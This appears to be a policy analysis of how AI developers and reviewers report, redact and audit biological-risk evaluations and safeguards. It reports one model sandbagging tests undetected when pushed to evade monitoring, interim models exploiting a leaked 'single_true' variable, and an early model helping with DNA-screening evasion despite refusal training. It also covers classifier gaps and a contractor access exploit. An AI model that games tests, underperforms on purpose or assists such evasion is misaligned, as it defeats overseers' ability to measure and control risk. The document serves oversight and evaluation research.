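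### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The most important biological disclosure in August was a failure of the safeguards on which the February rating depended. Anthropic pays contractors to converse with its models and rate their answers on what it calls human feedback platforms. The classifier guards didn't run on these platforms from their introduction in May 2025 until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

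The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so none of the affected traffic reached the systems Anthropic uses to look for misuse. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", its term for the relatively unskilled attackers in the chapter on known weapons.

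The failure contradicts passages in the February report. Anthropic had put the number of exempt users at a few hundred, not counting the life sciences company and Claude Gov, but tens of thousands of contractors had in effect been exempt over the period. It had also described regular tests that sent the same prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that the guards blocked the same content everywhere, but it didn't list the contractor platforms. Anthropic had written that it would treat any failure of the guards as worse than the availability of a universal jailbreak, and that it expected such failures to be rare.

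Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to review the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both good and bad uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

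That conclusion is probably right, but the search had a weakness. Anthropic suggested that an attacker could have gained access by taking a red-teaming job. Dangerous questions would have looked like normal work in that role, so the red-teaming transcripts needed the closest reading, but staff read only 30 of about 378. Even if all 30 were harmless, statistically about 35 of the 378 could still have been real misuse. The result also depends on how reliably Sonnet 5 spots dangerous conversations. If it missed one in a million exchanges, about 133 would have gone unread.

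A second failure affected the same platforms. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

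Anthropic now rates the February risk from known weapons as low instead of very low. A cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic deserves credit for the correction and for how much detail it published about the failure. Its policy requires it to track and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and here the requirement worked. Mowshowitz thinks better of the company after reading the August report, on the assumption that it isn't silently leaving out the worst.

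The unredacted February report wouldn't have revealed the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so the redacted passages can't have covered them. A government official or independent scientist reading the full text would have seen the same figure of a few hundred exempt users and had no reason to doubt it.

Someone could have found the gap by sending a dangerous test question through a contractor's account, or by asking why none of the 133 million exchanges appeared in the misuse logs. Both would have required access to Anthropic's systems, and the second also required knowing that the platforms were worth checking. Anthropic believes the discovery of the gap implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

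## Outside reviewers who read the fuller version

A developer can also show the withheld text to an outside reviewer. The hazardous details stay private, as they would in a government filing, but the reviewer tells the public whether the cuts matter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions.

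A reviewer could safely tell readers much of what they can't learn from a redacted chapter on biological risk. For example, a reviewer who had read the redacted passage on jailbreaks in Anthropic's February Risk Report could say, without describing any jailbreak, whether the tests support the claim that most jailbreaks make the model less capable.

### When Anthropic has to bring in a reviewer

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to "work toward" regular public reviews of its Risk Reports. The section requires a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

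Anthropic counts a model as highly capable only if it concludes that the model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Biological ability doesn't count toward this threshold, so Anthropic could redact a whole chapter on biological risk without being required to have it reviewed.

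Whether a report is significantly redacted depends on what "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body separate from the board) can each make that judgment, but external safety researchers can't.

Once both conditions hold, Anthropic must share every section of the report with at least one reviewer. The biological chapters could therefore go to a reviewer because of a finding about AI research, but not because of one about biology. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a public or private review of a whole report or particular sections.

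Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust has to approve them. Reviewers need experience with tests of dangerous capabilities and with the ways such tests can mislead. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone at the company. Anthropic wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, which rules out teams that depend entirely on continued work with AI companies.

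The terms of access are good as written. Anthropic can withhold text from a reviewer only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and it expressly rules out withholding text merely because it is sensitive or might leak. The legal exception would still cover classified information. Reviewers can't publish confidential information, but they can otherwise write what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

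### Four questions about each set of redactions

A reviewer has to judge the report's evidence and reasoning, and also its redactions: their scope, whether the stated justifications for them are right, whether the redactions fairly balance Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether they are material to any disagreement the reviewer has with the report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) provides examples of the answers. It concerns a separate document from March about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR read five passages missing from the public version. The table compares METR's answers with what a reviewer could say about the ten redactions in the February chapter on known biological weapons.

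| Question | METR on the sabotage report | What a reviewer could say about the biological chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Five passages, mostly intellectual property | Whether each redaction hides a sentence or several pages |
| Justification | Mostly right, though METR would add "operational security" to one label | Whether the two unexplained redactions had a good reason |
| Balance | Reasonable, though Anthropic could publish part of one passage at little cost | Whether Anthropic could have published the number of jailbreaks it tested |
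| Materiality | Little influence on METR's conclusions | Whether the hidden evidence supports the "very low" risk rating |

None of the answers in the last column would help an attacker, and nobody with only the public text can give them.

The questions cover only marked redactions, though, so they miss facts that the report omits without marking. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and some of the answers led METR to soften or drop an objection. METR learned, for instance, that an automated check of Anthropic's training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. It didn't assess whether Anthropic should have put such facts in the report. Comparable omissions in the biological chapters would be the number of people in the uplift trial and the meaning of "± 13%". A reviewer could still object to those omissions when judging whether the report contains enough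 information.

METR reviewed another chapter of the February Risk Report, on automated research, in a similar way. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), there were no specific redactions for it to comment on, but the chapter relied substantially on unpublished evidence, mainly a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Five had at first given answers that suggested it might, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR found that one of the five never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

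METR also pointed out that the lowest probability the employees could choose was "<50%", which is far from ruling something out. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence outside the report. Chapters on biological risk contain similar one-line summaries, such as the statement that everyone in the uplift trial "hit critical failures". A reviewer with the graders' notes could tell readers whether this result is as reassuring as it sounds.

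### More access, more redactions

Anthropic's control over METR's reviews has changed, and so has the amount it removes.

| METR's review | What METR saw | Could Anthropic veto it? | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | Unpublished supplement and answers to questions | Yes | Nothing |
| August report, misalignment | The internal version of the report | Yes | Nothing |
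| August report, automated research | The private version and extensive other data | No | METR describes every removal that mattered to its conclusions |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, October | Extensive internal data | No | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

As a safeguard on the veto over the February review, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. On the August misalignment chapter, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

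In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto what they publish. It can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

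Anthropic soon made heavy use of its remaining power to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) kept its main conclusions but lost most of the best evidence for them. Anthropic withheld this evidence for commercial reasons, because it could speed up other AI developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

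The chair of a House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White conceded that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off. A private reviewer had therefore read evidence that a parliamentary committee couldn't get. The public still can't verify that evidence and has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has much less reason to play down the risk.

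The October team saw raw internal data, while Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from a report, so Anthropic had far more to cut from the October team's review. The two "nothing" entries in the table therefore don't prove greater openness. A biologist with the October team's access would see working jailbreaks and laboratory protocols, and their review would normally be heavily redacted. Those redactions would be better justified, though, because publishing a protocol is dangerous in a way that helping a competitor usually isn't.

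Even a redacted review can reveal a difference between the public and private versions of a document. The public August report estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two. The private version added that the central estimate was just below two and that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Redaction marks in the public version could not have alerted readers to this difference. A biological chapter could mislead in the same way if the public version put a model below a threshold and the private version called it a close decision.

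In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of July 15 was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's opinion doesn't make outside review mandatory, because under section 3.6 the conclusion has to be Anthropic's own.

METR has used the same kind of disclosure with other developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it notes. The report is about misalignment, but a biological review could easily include a similar statement.

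### Who has reviewed the biological chapters

METR did not look at the two chapters on chemical and biological weapons for its February review. It disclosed this in a footnote and acknowledged that it lacked the relevant expertise. Its reviews of the August report cover other chapters.

SecureBio has the expertise and appears to have done at least one review of this kind. It wrote a report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report, and apparently had access to the non-public data behind the risk determination and got answers to its follow-up questions. In October Anthropic named SecureBio as one of the evaluators it works with. But such reviews aren't routine. When Anthropic published its model report for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it disclosed no outside assessment of the non-public evidence on biological risk, although that evidence included a lot of expert judgment that readers couldn't check.

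Anyone relying on a SecureBio review should look for the disclosures METR makes about what the reviewers saw, what Anthropic could remove, and whether the conclusions depend on anything it did remove. Without these disclosures, a favorable review could mean that the evidence was good or that the reviewers weren't free to describe its faults.

SecureBio also has a conflict of interest that Anthropic's rules don't address. The rules cover financial interests and personal relationships, but they don't stop a reviewer from grading tests it helped to build. *SecureBio*, an online profile of the organization, lists three tests that SecureBio co-developed and Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, including the long virology tasks and the DNA screening task. The conflict matters for judging whether the tests measure the right thing. It matters much less for the marked redactions in the February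 report, which all concern safeguards. Judging those redactions takes expertise in both jailbreaks and pathogens, so it might be best to have two reviewers for the same chapter.

### Objections to reviewers chosen by the developer

A company may pick reviewers who are likely to be kind to it. Approval by the Trust helps, but the Trust can only accept or reject the candidates Anthropic proposes. The problem is worse when the company also pays the reviewers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding this work and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture's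 work will include testing safeguards, so it could bear directly on biological risk.

Anthropic's veto was a serious flaw in the earlier reviews, and METR wanted to limit the company to redactions. The October terms fixed this for METR, and any reviewer of the biological chapters should get the same terms. Anthropic never blocked the earlier reviews, but it is hard to know how reassuring that is. METR agreed with the company's overall risk rating on sabotage and on automated research, so Anthropic had little reason to block those reviews. Its response to a reviewer who concludes that a risk is high will be more informative.

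A reviewer who reads only what the developer wrote will also miss the problems the developer missed. An outside reader of the unredacted February report would not have learned about the gap in the biological classifiers, because Anthropic didn't know about it. Anthropic's answer is to place evaluators inside the company, where they can talk to employees and look for problems that no report mentions. That is a good answer if some of them know enough biology to ask about the right systems.

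In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund object that the company decides what to redact and that review is mandatory only under narrow conditions. Anthropic had argued that broader review wasn't feasible because no well-established organizations existed to do it. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to work with them, which would show demand. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. It and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. This weakens the argument that broader review isn't feasible, but the conditions for mandatory review haven't changed.

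Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why Anthropic would ever not want a review. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, considers reviews high-stakes and experimental. Mowshowitz answers that a Risk Report doesn't block a model's release, so Anthropic can simply have it reviewed. That seems right for biology in particular, where Anthropic could require a review whenever a model reaches an existing biological threshold and the public version of the relevant chapter is significantly redacted.

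Mowshowitz also worries that reviews will come too late. The policy asks reviewers for public comments within 30 days of receiving a report, but METR published its two reviews of the August report about ten and twelve weeks after the report came out. By then Anthropic had released the results for Claude Mythos 5.1.

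## What OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI publish about biological tests

If no outside reviewer has read the fuller version of a report, readers have only what the developer chose to publish. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all publish model reports that cover biological risk. OpenAI describes its tests at length in its system cards, while Google splits its results between a model card and a separate safety report. Meta sorts its tests by whether the questions are public. xAI assesses biological weapons together with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

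### OpenAI's tests and thresholds

OpenAI now publishes the test scores that would worry it, which it kept private in spring 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, gives an "indicative threshold" for each test in the table below. The first three tests are for OpenAI's High capability level, which is about novices making a known pathogen. The other four are for its Critical level, which is about experts making a new one. Where OpenAI tested more than one version of the model, the table shows the best score.

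| Test | Size | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, with open-ended answers | 108 questions | 54%, from 19 PhD scientists | 41% |
| Tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up only by doing the work | 60 questions | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | 63% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on 52 protocols | 36.4%, from 12 PhD experts | 48% |
| Whether variants of a virus shell will assemble | 1,100 predictions | 0.600 | 0.528 |
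| Effects of mutations in a human protein | 411 mutations, about half given as examples | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 3 viruses, 35 receptor proteins | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria | 30 days of sequencing | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

For ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the threshold is the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, so a model has to beat about four in five of them. The Critical thresholds are less well supported. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts for three of the four, calls its approach preliminary and admits that those three were difficult to set. This is a reasonable start, and publishing the thresholds before a model reaches them makes it harder for OpenAI to change them unnoticed.

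TroubleshootingBench partly addresses Ho and Berg's objection that an attacker could look up the protocols in ProtocolQA. Scientists wrote down procedures they had personally used in the lab, and if a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps. They then added realistic mistakes and described how the experiment failed.

Astra beat the threshold on these unpublished protocols but, oddly, fell well short of it on the well-known ones in ProtocolQA. The ProtocolQA experts may have been better, or they may have been able to look things up. The descriptions of the two tests omit whether the experts could use the internet and how long they had, without marking that anything was left out. It is hard to see how either detail would help an attacker.

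The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* listed the same three High-level tests in November 2025, so readers have been able to follow them for about a year. That may end soon, because OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, which it suspects are saturated or nearly so, meaning that they can no longer show much improvement. This is plausible for the tacit knowledge test but surprising for TroubleshootingBench, where Astra got fewer than half of the questions right. Perhaps many of the questions it missed are flawed, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in its description of the test.

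### How refusals change a score

Astra got 38 of the 60 tacit knowledge questions right, or 63%, which is below the 80% threshold. It refused or only partly answered about 16 others. OpenAI therefore reports a second score of 90%, which counts those as correct. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its scores, and by that method Astra would have got 86% (38 out of 44).

The model is below the threshold only if refusals count as failures, which is the least useful way to count them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both numbers and pointing out how many refusals there were.

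OpenAI could have done better still by publishing a measured score for the tacit knowledge test. It has a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and it reports that version's results on several Critical tests. The text about the tacit knowledge test gives only the original score and the adjusted one, so readers know only that the model's real ability is probably between 63% and 90%.

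### A test on bat coronaviruses

The coronavirus test probably comes closest to a real danger of any in the table. An academic collaborator gave OpenAI unpublished measurements of how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through the cell-surface protein ACE2 from 35 mammals. The model had to predict and rank measurements it hadn't seen.

OpenAI says the original experiments were safe because the researchers tested existing spike proteins without adding mutations and put them on stand-in viruses that couldn't reproduce. It also says a high score would be worrying because the same skills could help someone with a harmful project. Astra scored 0.42, the helpful-only version 0.45, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 0.43.

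These scores are hard to interpret because the accompanying text doesn't define the "composite score" or give a simple method's score for comparison. OpenAI does give a comparison for the virus shell test, where a freely available protein model scores 0.288. Without one, a coronavirus score of 0.45 could be barely better than guessing or more than halfway to something useful. Publishing the definition and a comparison score wouldn't reveal anything about the viruses.

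The text also leaves out the collaborator's name, although OpenAI names the companies behind the virus shell test (Dyno Therapeutics) and the human protein test (Velocity Bio). The text does not mark any of these omissions.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on October 30 for a model aimed at life sciences research, also has sections on all four Critical tests in the table. OpenAI expects to change the methods and thresholds as it learns more, so readers who compare models will need to check that the test stayed the same.

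### A score of zero

Astra scored 0.0% on an older protein test that OpenAI is retiring, against a threshold of 30% set by OpenAI. In each task, the model saw five candidate proteins and wasn't told that exactly one would bind to a target.

A score of zero is suspiciously low, because a model that picked one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.6% is well below that. The scoring rule, which the text doesn't give, might explain this. If a model could name several candidates but got credit only for naming exactly the right one, a model that always named more than one would score zero, even if the right one was always among them.

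OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had worked out how many proteins would bind from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". Nobody could have discovered this from the scores alone, so it is good that OpenAI disclosed it. But a leak of this kind would explain a score that was too high, not a score of zero.

The model could also have done badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests without getting caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, but there is no particular evidence that it did so here. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises a similar worry about the biological scores of Astra's successor. Readers can't tell from a percentage whether a model underperformed deliberately, and even someone with the transcripts might struggle to.

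### Bio-Probe and other new tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, rates both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for biological and chemical risk. According to Mowshowitz, their results got slightly worse on the High-level tests and slightly better overall on the Critical tests. Mowshowitz doubts that the models should count as Critical but isn't confident.

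The card also describes several new tests, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the descriptions. One test, Bio-Probe, uses 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and haven't made public. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A model that was good at this could help researchers, and presumably attackers, avoid experiments that would fail.

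Secrecy protects Bio-Probe from contamination, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the questions were fair. This problem should be temporary, because once the academics publish their results, OpenAI could release any harmless questions and replace them with new ones.

The test's small size is a bigger limitation. Suppose each result produced one prediction and a model favored the correct outcome on 15 of the 21. Its score would be 71%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 86%, so the model might be excellent or no better than chance. Readers would also need to know how many of the hypotheses were true. If 15 of the 21 were, a model could get the same 71% by always predicting that the hypothesis was true. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which seems right.

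Sequitur Research, an outside group, tested how much laboratory work the model could do alone in a simulation. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of the results, a job that would take weeks in a real laboratory. It had to plan the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes, and nobody could steer it once a run had started. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well equipped, so a good result would be weaker evidence of how much the model could help an attacker with a few secondhand machines.

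Turner quotes OpenAI's admission that it doesn't yet have a threshold for this test. The admission is welcome, because the alternative was a number with no stated meaning. But without a threshold, OpenAI can decide after seeing the results whether they are alarming.

In a third test, EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI grades each method separately for accuracy and novelty. Accuracy is easy to measure against results the model hasn't seen, but novelty is much more a matter of judgment, so readers need to know who or what graded it.

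### Findings that stayed with the testers

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive, non-public information about biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts, like someone with no specialized knowledge looking for dangerous ideas. In the passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI says it isn't publishing specific findings because they could draw attention to harmful biological insights.

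This is an attention hazard and perhaps the strongest case for secrecy, because a list of the model's best ideas for new biological threats would be useful to almost nobody except attackers. OpenAI told readers that it was withholding the findings and why, so this counts as a marked redaction even though nothing is blacked out.

The secrecy was stricter than usual. No one outside the testing group received the details, so governments apparently didn't either, unless an official was in the group. This protects the information well, but if the experts found something worrying, the people who could prepare for it may not know.

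OpenAI published the experts' overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is only partly reassuring, because the prompts imitated a beginner, whereas OpenAI's Critical level is about experts. A specialist who asked detailed questions might have got much more out of the model. The verdict is also a short extract from an internal report, and readers can't tell whether the rest was equally reassuring. The quoted passage omits how long the experts spent and whether they agreed with each other, both of which OpenAI could safely have published.

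OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its GPT-6 Astra card as "a public summary of our internal Safeguards Report". The internal report includes details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for the public, such as information that attackers could use. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership relied on the internal report when they decided that the safeguards were good enough for release.

Readers learn from OpenAI's general notice that a fuller version exists and roughly why they can't see it, but not where material was left out. In Anthropic's February Risk Report, by contrast, readers can see that something is missing from the paragraph on jailbreaks. OpenAI's approach also easily complies with SB 53, whose duty to justify redactions probably doesn't cover a separately written summary.

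### What SecureBio's account adds

OpenAI lets SecureBio test its models before release and publish its own findings. The GPT-6 Astra card summarizes SecureBio's work on that model, including a score of 0.728 on the test of getting around DNA screening. The card also reports that one answer was the first SecureBio had seen to get full credit on both criteria, though SecureBio's experts weren't sure it would work in practice. OpenAI published this worrying result without revealing the design.

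SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a summary published on December 2 alongside a full technical report, repeats the older model's score of 0.728, which confirms that OpenAI quoted it correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower, at 0.698. On the VCT it scored about 61%, roughly three points above the older model and well above the expert baseline of 21.6%. It also did a little better on the human pathogen test but worse on molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge.

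These scores suggest little change, but SecureBio's main finding was a drop in refusals. Besides running classifiers, developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological classifiers disabled. This version refused only 2.1% of SecureBio's requests for help with getting around DNA screening, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

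In some cases the model swapped the dangerous DNA sequence for a harmless one and then helped anyway. SecureBio points out that the same advice might work on the dangerous sequence.

SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused everything throughout, so ordinary users would probably never have encountered the flaw. It still mattered, because attackers sometimes get past classifiers and developers switch them off for trusted users.

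Publishing all this does not seem to have reduced safety. Readers learned about a failure and its repair, but no biology that an attacker could use. The published dates also show how little time outside testers get. SecureBio received the model on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received the updated versions on November 6 and finished its report on November 13, four days before the release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

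### Meta's public and private tests

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 11, 2026) covers a fairly small model (32 billion parameters) for writing and understanding code. Meta released the model with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. SB 53 probably didn't require the report. By a common rule of thumb, the model would have to train on about 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to reach the law's computing threshold, far more than developers normally use for a model of this size.

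Meta sorts its chemical and biological tests by what they measure and by how sensitive they are.

| | Public | Private, dual-use | Private, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | LitQA, WMDP | VCT, Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
| Designing experiments | BioLP-Bench, ProtocolQA, SeqQA | None | Meta BioProtocol Proxy |

Because the model is open, outsiders can check Meta's public results by downloading the model and the questions and running the tests themselves. Meta publishes the exact settings it used, including the instructions it gave the model, how much randomness it allowed and the maximum length of an answer. It also reports that the model did best on text-only chemical and biological tests when it had no standing instructions. A developer that cared only about looking safe would have had no reason to look for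 the setup with the highest score.

SecureBio could check three of the private tests because they are its own. The other two have Meta's name on them, and only Meta and anyone it shares them with can run them.

The BioProtocol Proxy matters a lot because it is the only private test of experimental design in the table. Meta explains its relevance by saying that the high-risk tests cover work that applies directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. The overview sensibly doesn't name the agents. Meta also reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model it used for comparison, refused 3% to 4% of the questions on the two Meta tests. These refusals don't weaken Meta's case, because they would make gpt-oss-120b look slightly less capable than it is and Meta's model look riskier by comparison.

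That case depends on comparing the model with others that people can already download. Meta tested Code World Model against gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and its own Llama 4 Maverick. It found that Code World Model consistently did no better than the other three, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk. This reasoning is sound within limits, because an attacker gains little from a new model if an equally good one is already available.

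But the comparison can't show how dangerous any of the four models is. McCaslin and colleagues see the same weakness in comparing a model only with its predecessors. The argument also gets weaker whenever a model is the best one available, and it would be no help to the first developer to release a dangerous model.

The biggest gap, which Meta discloses, is that it didn't try retraining the model to remove its refusals or make it better at dangerous work, because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. Meta intends to explore this kind of test in future.

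The assumption is weak for an open model. One capable person could retrain it and post the result online, where attackers could download it without knowing how to retrain a model themselves. Meta couldn't then recall the model. The omission may not matter much here, because someone could also retrain the three comparison models, which did at least as well on the tests. For a more capable open model, it would be a serious flaw and the first one readers should look for.

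Meta gives 95% confidence intervals for its chemical and biological results, but warns that they combine uncertainty from the limited number of questions with uncertainty from the model answering the same question differently each time. Running a test many times reduces only the second kind. A short test can therefore give very consistent scores and still be a poor measure of what the model knows.

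### Google's cards and safety reports

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page refers readers to Google's safety reports for full test results and to its model cards for summaries. The *Model cards* page describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews" and lists one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on October 13, 2026. If a model card contains little about biology, that doesn't show that Google is hiding the rest, which may be in the model's safety report if Google has published one.

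Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the company's framework to one model. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four areas, along with cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation.

Separating the two documents is reasonable, since most people who look up a model don't want pages of virology results, but readers then have to combine the information themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's known limitations, its acceptable uses and the approach to evaluating content safety. Details that appear only in the earlier card would earn no credit under STREAM.

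Google's safety framework was at version 3.0 when the Gemini 3 Pro report came out in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, replaced it on April 17, before the latest update to the Gemini 4 Argon card. Anyone comparing the two generations should therefore check whether the threshold for biological risk changed.

The VCT would be a good test of whether Google's reporting has improved. Google left out the expert scores in 2025. Adding them would take one line and would let readers see whether the model beats virologists.

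### xAI's Grok cards

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, assesses the model's behavior under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. A separate chapter covers abilities with both good and bad uses, and its first section is on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI states that it describes its methods and results for each risk, and that it carried out this part of the assessment under its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework.

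A refusal rate measures how a model behaves, but it doesn't show what the model could do for someone who gets past the refusals.

Readers also need to know which version of a model the company tested. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) discloses that the company tested a "near-final" version and that it trains the model to refuse requests that would make biological weapons easier to develop. The small difference between that version and the final one probably doesn't matter much, but the refusal training could matter more because refusals can lower a score, as they did on OpenAI's tacit knowledge test.

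Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several agents working together. Several agents that check each other's work might do better on a long biological task than one agent. An attacker would use whichever mode worked better, so a biological test score from the weaker mode would understate the risk.

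## Government testers and the findings they keep confidential

Developers also let two governments test their models for biological risk before release. The US tester is a center within the Commerce Department, first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since fall 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Participation is voluntary, whereas large developers must send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services.

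This testing also differs from filings such as the Model Reports that go to the EU's AI Office, in which a company describes its own tests. Here officials test the model themselves, so they may know things about it that its developer doesn't, even if they have never read the developer's unredacted report.

### What the US agreements provide

The US center announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and by then it had renegotiated the first two. A spokesperson described those two as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

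NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the fullest public description of the access that CAISI, a NIST center, has to developers' models. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. When OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its tacit knowledge test, refusals obscured the model's ability, which a tester could measure with a version that never refuses.

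Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials could presumably ask questions based on secret knowledge of weapons programs. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that had not yet been released. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, from DeepLearning.AI, lists biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons as the subjects of the tests.

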